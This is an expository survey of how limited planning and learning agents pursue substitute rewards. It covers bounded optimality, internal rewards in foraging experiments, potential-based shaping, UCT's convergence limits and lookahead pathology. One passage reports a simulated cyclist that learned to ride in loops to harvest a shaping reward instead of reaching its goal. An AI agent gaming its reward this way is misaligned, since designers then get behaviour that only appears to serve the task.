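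Q-learning could learn to avoid the whisky if the designers recorded the move that the agent chose, instead of the one it made while drunk. The stumbling would then count as part of the environment, and Q-learning would take it into account. The agent's reward function and learning algorithm would be unchanged, so whether it appeared to care about staying sober would depend on which move the designers had labelled as its action.

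## Giving a limited agent a different goal

A designer who knows what errors a limited agent makes can change its reward so that those errors lead it to achieve more of what the designer wants.

The two-step planner preferred option A, which paid 1 immediately, to option B, which paid 3 at the third step. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 at the second step of B, the planner compares 1 with 2, chooses B, and earns the 3 that the stated objective counts. The bonus makes its reward function less accurate, but the planner now makes the same choice as the ideal maximiser.

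### Judging the program instead of each action

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that the best action at every moment is the wrong standard for a machine that takes time to think. A chess program that searched to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. Requiring the best series of calculations before each move has a similar problem, because working out which calculations are best also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

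Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, applies to the whole program. Let 𝓛_M be the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and let *V(l, M, E)* be the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in the set of environments *E*. A bounded-optimal program is then

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,E)$$

At least one program always meets this definition, because a machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs. The best program may still choose badly in some situations. For example, the best chess program for a machine may blunder in endgames if every improvement to its endgames would take up memory that is more useful for its openings.

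The definition depends only on what the program achieves, so the program need not contain the utility function. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that reads addresses and sends letters to bins. Its designer wants accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams. The machine has several rules, such as neural networks of different sizes, each of which takes a known time and recommends a bin with a known average quality. Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If each letter must leave after six seconds, the best program runs only the second rule. This program contains no description of jams or accuracy, although the goal "sort the mail accurately" would predict its behaviour well.

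Russell and Subramanian prove that a single rule is enough whenever the deadline is known. If the deadline is random, a quick rule followed by a slower one can do better, because the machine already has an answer if the next letter arrives early. In their simulated mail room, with about six letters arriving per minute, the best sequence of rules did about 7 per cent better than the best single rule.

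### The optimal reward problem

Searching through every program is infeasible for anything complicated. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) propose a narrower search, in which the designer mostly keeps the agent's planning or learning method and looks for a better reward.

A reward function normally does two jobs, since it measures how well the agent has done and also guides what the agent does. Sorg and colleagues use a separate function for each. The *objective reward* expresses what the designer wants, and the *internal reward* is what the agent maximises. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

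$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_O(h)\;\big|\;\text{the agent maximises }R\,\big]$$

where *h* is the resulting history, *U_O(h)* is the designer's total or average reward over that history, and 𝓡 is the set of internal rewards under consideration. If 𝓡 includes the objective reward, the best internal reward can't do worse than it.

They distinguish six agents by their reward and by their other settings, such as how far ahead they plan or how fast they learn.

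| Reward | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A: conventional agent | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E: boundedly optimal agent | F |

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, so performance can't fall. In symbols, A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F and B ≤ E. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E is strictly better than B for many environments and kinds of limit.

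They also conjecture that a different reward stops helping once the agent's limits are gone. They state this as no difference between E and F, but their reason is that an unlimited agent can already maximise the objective reward, which implies no difference between C and F. If C and F are equal, a good internal reward can narrow the gap between a limited agent and an unlimited one, but the limited agent can never outperform the unlimited one.

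### The foraging experiments

Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so the experiments compare agent A with an approximation of agent D. In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The bird sees the worm, learns how its own actions work, and plans *d* steps ahead, ignoring any reward beyond that. From some positions it needs to look eight steps ahead to find any reward. A bird with a shorter horizon will often expect no reward from any action and choose at random.

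Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an internal reward with two parts:

$$R_I=\beta_E\times[\text{1 if it has just eaten}]+\beta_c\Big(1-\frac1c\Big)$$

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action it last took two steps ago earns half of β_c, and one it last took 20 steps ago earns 95 per cent. When no worm is within its horizon, the bird therefore tries actions it hasn't taken recently, and so searches more systematically than it would by moving at random.

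The researchers searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird ignores its rewards and acts at random, so no reward can help. From depth 8 upwards it can always plan a route to the worm, and the designer's reward is the best one. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the internal reward did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. The bird has five actions, so planning two more steps would multiply the work of a brute-force search by about 25.

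In the second experiment, the bird could plan almost without limit but saw the worm only when both were on the same square. It also could not remember where it had already looked.

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Maximises the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Maximises the best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
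| Unlimited, remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that moved at random ate about 700 times as many worms as the bird that tried to maximise worms. This is probably because the maximising bird treats whatever it sees as the complete state of the world. Once it has found a worm at the end of one corridor, it may have recorded food only there, so it keeps returning, although the next worm is always somewhere else.

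The best internal reward gives a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird has not done recently. Judged by its reward function, this bird wants variety much more than food. It still gets 65 per cent as much food as the unlimited bird, even though its model is useless for predicting where the worm is.

Another experiment had a dark room in the middle of the grid, with two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward penalised places where the bird's predictions had been poor, so the bird walked round the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The best agent that always took the detour ate 0.0903.

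The method also helped in a standard test in which a Q-learning agent has to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer wants the agent to do this in as few steps as possible. Rewarding the agent at each step with the height of the tip minus 0.1 worked better than only counting steps, except when the agent's value function was too coarse to make use of the height.

### Shaping that leaves the ideal policy alone

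An agent may also pursue an internal reward at the expense of the task. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a simulated cyclist, which they had rewarded for heading towards a goal, learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. The designer gives every state *s* a number *L(s)*, its *potential*. For each step from *s* to *s′*, the agent then gets an extra reward of

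$$\gamma L(s')-L(s)$$

With γ = 1, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when the potential drops back, so riding in a loop adds no net reward.

Adding the extra rewards over *H* steps shows why they affect a limited planner and an ideal maximiser differently. Every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)\big]=\gamma^H L(s_H)-L(s_0)$$

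The agent can't change *L(s₀)*, the potential of its current state. If the agent discounts and looks infinitely far ahead, the other term shrinks to zero, so the extra rewards don't change how it ranks its policies. If it stops planning after *H* steps, the term γ^*H* *L(s_H)* remains, which is equivalent to adding a cut-off score to the last state it considers.

The two-step planner shows how this *potential-based shaping* differs from a plain bonus. Suppose γ = 1, the two states on the way through B each have a potential of 3, and every other state has a potential of 0.

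| Option and reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total of two steps | Total of three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stated objective | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B, plain bonus of 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B, potential-based shaping | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both changes make the two-step planner choose B. But with the plain bonus, a planner that looks three steps ahead would value B at 5 and prefer it to a third option that paid 4. With the potential, that planner would value B correctly.

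Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. But their guarantee covers only the optimal policy. If the designer gave a dead end a high potential, a planner that looks only two steps ahead would walk into it.

### What a reward can do that a cut-off score cannot

*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves that potential-based rewards and cut-off scores are equivalent, in that each can reproduce the preferences the other gives a planner. It also shows that unrestricted rewards can express preferences that cut-off scores cannot. If two routes of equal length start and end in the same states and yield the same original reward, a cut-off score must treat them equally because it depends only on where the planner ends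 up, but an unrestricted reward can favour one of them.

This freedom doesn't help a planner whose only limit is its depth, because an exact estimate of the value beyond the cut-off already makes its choices correct. It does help planners that also make errors inside the search. Sorg and colleagues tested planners that sampled two outcomes for each action, in 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits where a fifth of all moves went wrong. Even with exact values at the cut-off, planners that looked one step ahead earned more than those that looked three, because each extra step added sampling error. With general rewards that the program learned as it ran, planners came close to optimal play at every depth tested.

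UCT, the tree search that samples futures and averages their results, showed a similar pattern in mazes where moves never failed. It did worse looking 15 steps ahead with exact values at the cut-off than looking five steps ahead. At a depth of five, it did better with a cut-off score that the program had learned than with the exact values. A planner that makes other mistakes may therefore do better with an inaccurate estimate of the future than with an accurate one.

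There is a point at which a reward stops looking like a goal. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe how a program can adjust an agent's internal reward during its lifetime, following the slope of the designer's reward much as policy-gradient methods do. They prove that a flexible enough reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model of the world. Suppose the designer wants the planner to give each action *a* in state *s* the score *C(s,a)*, and its model predicts next states with probabilities *T*. The designer can set

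$$R(s,a)=C(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}C(s',a')$$

The planner then adds the future value that its model predicts, which gives *C(s,a)*. For example, if turning left should score 1 but a faulty model predicts that it leads to a place worth 5, then with γ = 0.9 the planner adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The reward for turning left therefore has to be 1 − 4.5 = −3.5.

This construction needs a separate entry for every state and action, so it is a list of instructions written as a reward. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, in which the reward function only restates the policy. The foraging bird's reward, which has two weights, makes sense as a description of what the bird pursues, but a table of corrections to a faulty model does not make sense as a description of an agent's goals, however well the agent performs with it.

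### Tastes and intentions

Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why animals want things other than descendants. In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels treat natural selection as a designer that gives a creature its utility function. If the creature fully understood how its actions affected its number of offspring, a utility function that counted only offspring would be best. A creature that understands this imperfectly does better if it values intermediate goods, such as food, for their own sake.

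For example, suppose berries add 2 to an animal's expected offspring and nuts add 3, but the animal believes nuts add only 1. If it cared only about offspring, it would eat the berries. If it also has a taste for fat worth 2, it values the nuts at 3 and eats them. A fixed instinct to eat nuts would have the same effect here, but a taste lets the animal use what it knows about its surroundings. If it sees a predator by the nut tree and correctly estimates that the danger subtracts 4, it values the nuts at −1 and eats the berries.

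The philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack make a related argument about intentions in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). An agent with limited time to think can't weigh every new option against everything else it might do. Once it has adopted a plan, it can reject most options that conflict with the plan without comparing their value. An override mechanism lets through the few conflicting options that look important enough to justify reconsidering the plan.

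Suppose 100 offers come up while an agent is carrying out a plan. Ten of them would each give the agent 5 more units of utility than the plan, and weighing any offer uses up 1 unit. An agent that weighs all of them gains 50 and loses 100, so it would do better to ignore them all. An agent with a quick check that lets through 12 offers, including eight of the good ones, gains 40 and loses 12. It also turns down two offers that it should have taken. Each of those refusals looks irrational by itself, but the agent does better with the check than without it. This is also the reason for judging an agent's program instead of its individual actions.

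The intention affects which options the agent considers, not how much it values them. The agent would have accepted either of the two good offers it ignored if it had considered them. An observer who saw only the refusals might mistakenly think that the agent valued its plan for its own sake. Commitment can also protect an agent from the effects of its changing horizon, as it did for the two-step planner that finished each plan in Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem.

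### When the agent or its environment changes

An internal reward compensates for an agent's particular limits in a particular environment. If either the limits or the environment changes, the reward may no longer suit the agent, as with the animal's taste for fat.

| Situation | True value of nuts | Value the animal gives them | Best alternative | Choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Berries, 2 | Nuts | 0 |
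| It learns what nuts are worth, and fish is available | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Fish, 4 | Nuts | 1 |
| Too much fat becomes harmful, and it doesn't know | −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Berries, 2 | Nuts | 3 |

In the second row, the animal would have chosen correctly if it had stayed ignorant, because it would have valued nuts at 3 and fish at 4. Its taste compensated for a false belief. Now that the belief is correct, the same taste makes it overvalue nuts. By the information test, the animal has acquired a different goal, because accurate information about offspring no longer leads it to the choice that produces the most offspring.

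The foraging bird would have the same problem if it could suddenly see the worm. Its reward puts a weight of 0.989 on variety, so an action it last took 20 steps ago earns about 0.45 more than one it took two steps ago. A worm is worth only 0.147, so the bird would sometimes pass up food to avoid repeating itself. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their experiments don't show how a bird would do if its abilities improved but its reward stayed the same.

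They did test a different environment, a second grid where a large fan replaced the dark room and blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model assumed that the worm's position didn't affect where the bird's moves would take it, so the bird tried to push through the wind when it should have gone round. The table gives the worms eaten per step.

| Internal reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
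| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult place | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other environment as in its own, though Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary. It is encouraging, but in both environments the bird's problem is a place that it models badly, and the solution is the same. A dislike of such places would presumably do harm if the only way to the food went through one. Other internal rewards have failed when an environment contained something their designers hadn't thought of. For example, agents rewarded for encountering things they can't predict can end up watching a screen of random images.

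Later work gives some support to the more hopeful view. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) learned internal rewards over many agent lifetimes. In small proof-of-concept tasks, these rewards also worked for other kinds of agent and after changes in how the environment responded. They argue that this is because a learned reward can describe what to aim for, whereas a learned policy describes only how to act. A reward that mainly corrects one planner's errors is less likely to transfer in this way.

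Designers could avoid the problem by choosing a new reward whenever the agent or its environment changes, but searching for one takes computation too. Jeshua Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) point out in *Strong Mitigation* that earlier work had ignored this computation. They call it *weak mitigation* when an agent does better with some internal reward than with the designer's, and *strong mitigation* when it does better by using part of a fixed computation budget to find such a reward than by using the whole budget to plan. For a planner with five actions, giving up one step of lookahead frees about four-fifths of the budget. If a good reward helps as much as two steps of lookahead, as it sometimes did for the foraging bird, the agent can do better by giving up one step to search for that reward.

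Bratman and colleagues divide the agent in two. One part chooses internal rewards and judges them by the designer's reward, and the other plans actions to maximise whichever reward the first has chosen. In the simplest version, the first part keeps a reward in place for a while, measures the results, and then tries another. They report strong mitigation in the board game Othello and in several small problems they built to match particular limits.

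Potential-based shaping is a less demanding safeguard, because the extra rewards stop affecting an agent's choices once it can plan far enough ahead. It may also reduce the computation needed to work out what someone else wants. Programs that infer a person's reward function from behaviour usually have to solve a planning problem for each reward function they consider. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes adding potentials to make those problems easier without changing their optimal policies, but demonstrates the idea only in a simplified setting.

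## Whether more computation restores the original goal

Designers adopt most of these substitutes to save computation, so more computation should undo them, and it often does. A planner that searches deeper or draws more samples usually maximises something closer to the stated objective, and some algorithms provably converge to the ideal choice as computation grows without bound. These convergence proofs don't rule out serious errors when computation is finite.

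### UCT's guarantee

The best-known guarantee of this kind is for the tree search algorithm UCT. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) considers problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It argues that as the number of simulations *n* grows, the average error in UCT's value estimate shrinks about as fast as log(*n*)/*n*, and the probability that UCT picks the wrong action falls to zero.

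The probability that UCT, a tree search algorithm, chooses the wrong action may fall very slowly as it runs more simulations. "Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" gives an upper bound on this probability that shrinks as a power of the number of simulations. The exponent depends on how much better the best action is than the next best. If the gap is 0.1, the exponent is about 0.000004 times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, halving the bound would take 2^259,200 times as many simulations. In the paper's experiments on random game trees, UCT did far better than the bound suggests and needed about as many simulations as a standard minimax search.

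Shah, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the proof also has a gap, because one step treats certain random quantities as independent when they are not. They prove convergence for a modified UCT whose exploration bonus grows with a power of the number of visits instead of its logarithm. Even then, extra simulations do not remove errors in the value estimates at the edge of the tree. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tree ten steps deep, an error of 10 at the edge can still shift the estimate at the root by about 3.5. To reduce that error, the designer has to use the computation to deepen the tree or improve the estimates.

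### A reward at the end of a chain

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a problem on which UCT takes an extremely long time. An agent faces a chain of *D* decisions, and at each one it can leave or continue. With *D* = 20, leaving at the first decision earns a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all 20 times earns 1.

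Until the search finds the 1, going on looks at least 0.05 worse than leaving, so UCT tries it only when the exploration bonus makes up the difference. Let *m_d* be the number of simulations that have gone on at least *d* times. Before the search can reach the end of the chain, these numbers must satisfy

$$m_{d-1}\ge 2m_d\qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{d-1}\ge\exp\!\Big(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\Big)$$

The first condition requires at least 8,192 visits to the seventh decision. The second condition then determines how many visits each earlier decision needs: about 28,000 for the sixth, more than 10¹⁵ for the fifth, and a number with over 800 billion digits for the fourth. An exhaustive search of the same tree would check about a million endings.

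Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended them to the selection formula that AlphaZero uses. With that formula, the time needed to find the reward grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^*D*, though the top exponent is somewhat smaller than *D*. Orseau and Munos assume that the prior policy favours neither action. A network that had learned to favour continuing could find the reward much sooner.

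Coquelin and Munos also propose a safer search with a larger bonus near the root. Its worst case grows only exponentially with depth, but it samples both branches almost equally for a very long time, even when one always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives a reward of 1.

UCT therefore leaves the chain at the first decision with any feasible amount of computation. An observer might think it disliked long projects, though it gives up only 0.05 by leaving.

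### How much value an error can cost

Singh and Yee derived a more reassuring result for agents that act on estimated values. Suppose an agent's estimate of every state's value is within ε of the correct one, and at each step it takes the action that looks best. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that its value loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

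The agent can lose up to 2γε on a single choice, as with a planner's estimates at its cut-off. If it repeats the mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to the bound, 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 19.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so estimates accurate to a tenth of a point still allow the agent to lose almost a fifth of the scale. An agent really can lose about this much. Suppose it can stay in a job that pays 0.5 per step or move for good to one that pays 0.697. Moving is worth 69.7. If the agent estimates the value of being in the old job at 69.8 and in the new one at 69.6, both estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, but staying looks better:

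$$0.5+0.99\times69.8=69.602\qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.697+0.99\times69.6=69.601$$

The agent faces the same comparison at the next step, so it stays for ever and gets 50.

The bound shrinks in proportion to ε, which supports the view that better estimates bring the agent back to its stated objective. But a designer who doesn't know the correct values doesn't know ε either. Singh and Yee mention that ε can still be bounded: if applying the Bellman equation once changes no estimate by more than κ, then ε is at most κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1 this way would require κ to be no more than about 0.00005.

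### Nearly the same value, different behaviour

An agent can lose very little value and still behave very differently from the ideal maximiser. Suppose an agent can spend its life either growing wheat, worth 100, or fishing, worth 99.9. If the two policies have no actions in common, an agent that fishes loses only 0.1% of the value, but predictions of its behaviour based on the ideal policy would be wrong at every step.

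If the agent's estimates can be wrong by 0.1, the errors determine whether it farms wheat or fishes. Random errors will lead some copies of the agent to farm and others to fish, while a consistent bias may lead all of them to fish. AIXItl, for example, would fish if the value of fishing were slightly easier to prove. The agent is certain to choose wheat only when its errors are below half the gap, or 0.05, and a designer who cares only about the stated objective has little reason to make it that accurate. But a designer who forgot to include the fish in the objective may lose much more than 0.1 if the agent fishes.

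Singh and Yee give a related warning about tasks with a single goal. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a place 100 steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best policy is worth about 0.00003 at the start. A policy that never reaches that place loses only that much value, even though it fails the task completely.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

More computation can also make an agent choose badly more often. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games in which deeper minimax search gives worse decisions. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. Judea Pearl studied it in a game where two players take turns dividing a board of ones and zeros and discarding part of it, until the last square determines the winner.

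Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, explain how errors can build up. Suppose every position has two moves, and the program's evaluation confuses wins with losses 10 per cent of the time, independently for each position. If both moves win, a search one move deeper misjudges the position only when it gets both wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time. If both moves lose, one error is enough to misjudge the position, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the time.

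The effect on decisions is clearest in a game where every winning position has exactly one winning move. Applying the same reasoning at each level, and letting the program toss a coin when both moves look equally good, gives these results:

| Plies searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |

The program would choose perfectly if it could search to the end of the game, because it would no longer use the evaluation. Until it can search that far, extra plies only give it more unreliable evaluations to combine.

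Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper, which puzzled researchers from the start. Nau (1983) describes a comparison between two closely related classes of games, in only one of which deeper search makes play worse. That class is Pearl's game, where the values of the squares are independent of one another. In the other class, the players' moves gradually build up the value of the final square, so nearby positions have similar values. Nearby chess positions are also similar in value. If one side is a queen ahead, for example, it is still winning in most of the positions that can follow.

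*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations that varied the similarity between neighbouring positions, the number of moves per position and the number of different scores the evaluation can give. Pathology, where looking further ahead leads to worse decisions, was more common with many moves, little similarity and few possible scores. Simulations by Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) had shown the same pattern.

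Nau and colleagues also found pathology in all three real games they tested. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, it affected 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions in the chess endgames, where deeper search still helped overall, and 19.7 per cent in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game for one player. The third game, a modified version of the African game Kalah, was pathological throughout when enough moves were available. *Thinking Too Much* describes how deeper search can also worsen the decisions of a program that has no opponent and is looking for a path across a map.

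A position with two losing moves is not necessarily pathological. If each losing move leaves the opponent two ways to win, searching two plies misjudges the position only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for no search. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game must have some pathological positions, because a game in which nobody ever faced two losing moves would always have the same winner. This shows that such positions must occur, but does not establish that any of them are pathological. Their calculation also assumes independent errors, and they acknowledge that an evaluation which is wrong about one position is often wrong about the next.

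Their remedy is still useful. The program estimates the error of each result and discards the deeper search's result when a direct evaluation seems more reliable. In Pearl's game, with evaluations that were wrong 20 per cent of the time, the program made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than minimax at a depth of seven.

### Pathology in UCT

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that UCT can have the same problem. In their artificial games, a *critical rate* sets how often an alternative to the best move turns a winning position into a losing one. At a rate of 1, every winning position has only one winning move. They prove that at this rate, UCT's decisions get worse with more search if its exploration constant is high enough, even if it correctly evaluates every position it visits as won or lost.

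The cause is averaging. With two moves per position, the share of positions that are winning for the agent changes as follows below the right move and the wrong one:

| Further moves | Winning after the right move | Winning after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The difference halves with every move. A search that explores all branches equally makes about half its visits at the deepest level, so as it grows, the averages for the two moves become nearly equal and the choice gets close to a guess. A search that looked only one move ahead, at the two resulting positions, would choose correctly every time.

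With 1,000 simulations, the theorem requires an exploration constant of about 8,500, whereas 1 is an ordinary value. But in experiments with games 50 moves long, Nguyen and Ramanujan found pathology at much lower values. For each setting, they compared searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every exploration constant they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and a lot of exploration. At 0.5, it hardly happened at all.

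More exploration therefore makes UCT worse in these games, although Coquelin and Munos recommend it as protection against their chain. A designer who doesn't know which kind of problem the agent will face can't choose an exploration setting that is safe for both kinds.

### Are the worst cases contrived?

One can reply that these problems arise only in proofs. In the chain, the best reward lies behind 20 increasingly bad exits, and in the artificial games the critical rate stays the same throughout. Real problems usually contain hints about where the good outcomes are, and designers give their programs evaluations and priors that use these hints. Chess programs improved for decades as hardware got faster, which is good evidence for this reply.

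The objection that these problems are artificial is more convincing for their exact numbers than for their general shape. Many worthwhile projects resemble the chain. The longer someone works on an irrigation channel, for example, the more they lose by abandoning it before the water flows. Nguyen and Ramanujan also didn't hide a single good ending among many bad ones, since their games treat both players alike and contain huge numbers of winning endings for each. In chess positions 36 plies into a game, they measured critical rates mostly below 0.1 or above 0.9, so parts of real games do resemble their pathological ones. They leave open whether UCT gets worse with more search in those parts.

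An opponent can also make rare cases common. The people and programs that beat KataGo by building rings of stones steered it into positions it would almost never have reached on its own.

### Improving one part at a time

Extra computation usually improves one part of an agent, such as its search depth, and leaves the rest unchanged. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, explains why this can do harm. It shows that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, satisfying the others is in general no longer the best policy. For example, a monopoly that makes a polluting product charges too much and so sells less of it, which limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly without dealing with the pollution may leave people worse off.

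A limited planner's errors can offset each other in the same way. Suppose an offer usually costs 1 but pays 1,000 with probability 0.004, so its immediate expected value is about 3. It also causes a loss of 5 a few steps later, so it is worth about −2 in total and the ideal maximiser refuses it.

| Samples | Search | Apparent value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, none with the win | Stops before the loss | −1 | Refuse |
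| Many | Stops before the loss | 3 | Accept |
| Few, none with the win | Includes the loss | −6 | Refuse |
| Many | Includes the loss | −2 | Refuse |

The planner with the least computation correctly declines the gamble because it misses both the rare win and the later loss. If its designer increases only the number of samples, it finds the win but still misses the loss, so it starts to accept. Sorg and colleagues found a real case of this when UCT did better with inaccurate scores at the points where its search stopped than with exact values.

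Lipsey and Lancaster show that a partial improvement can fail, but they give no reason to think that it usually will. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel asks why people who can't be perfectly rational should try to get closer. Her main example is *coherence*, which requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. She argues that becoming more coherent brings benefits, such as more accurate beliefs, but only if people do it in the right way.

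Suppose someone has a confidence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. These should add up to 1. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors of both beliefs, the person's inaccuracy is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both beliefs to 0.55 reduces it to 0.505 in either case, and lowering both to 0.5 reduces it to 0.5. Lowering only the second belief to 0.5 also makes the person more coherent, but raises the inaccuracy to 0.61 if it doesn't rain. The safe way to become more coherent is to move both beliefs together, straight towards the nearest coherent pair.

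That way is easy to find for two beliefs about the weather, but a planner would need to work out how its sampling error and short horizon interact in each decision, which may take as much computation as finding the ideal choice.

### Which substitutions fade

How more computation affects a substitute depends on whether the program uses the substitute as a provisional answer or as part of what it is computing.

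| Response to more computation | Substitutes |
|---|---|
| Fades | A cut-off that moves further away, if the weights on time are consistent; a limited number of independent samples; AlphaZero's pull towards its prior; random errors in value estimates, if the extra computation reduces them |
| Persists | A discount factor chosen for convenience; a moving horizon with equal weights; worlds that the designer left out; a plain bonus added to the reward; a learning rule that ignores overrides |
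| May get worse first | Averaging in UCT; minimax search with unreliable evaluations; AIXItl's provable values; errors that offset each other |

The substitutes in the first row may fade too slowly for more computation to help much, as the prior does when it gives a good action almost no probability. Placing AIXItl in the last row is also generous, because on some machines its choices never converge to AIXI's.

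For the substitutes that persist, more computation can take behaviour further from the ideal. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 per step and a reward of 2 per step after a ten-step wait. With γ = 0.93, the first has a discounted value of 14.3 and the second 13.8, although the second earns far more in the long run. A noisy agent that chooses in proportion to exp(value) picks the second 39 per cent of the time, and these mistakes help it achieve the stated objective. If more computation makes the agent ten times as sensitive to the difference in value, it picks the second only 1 per cent of the time.

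Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting UCT's performance against its search budget before relying on it. The same plot would expose the problem with this agent, but only if the designer measures performance by undiscounted reward. The agent would seem to improve with every increase in budget if the designer instead used the discounted total that it maximises.
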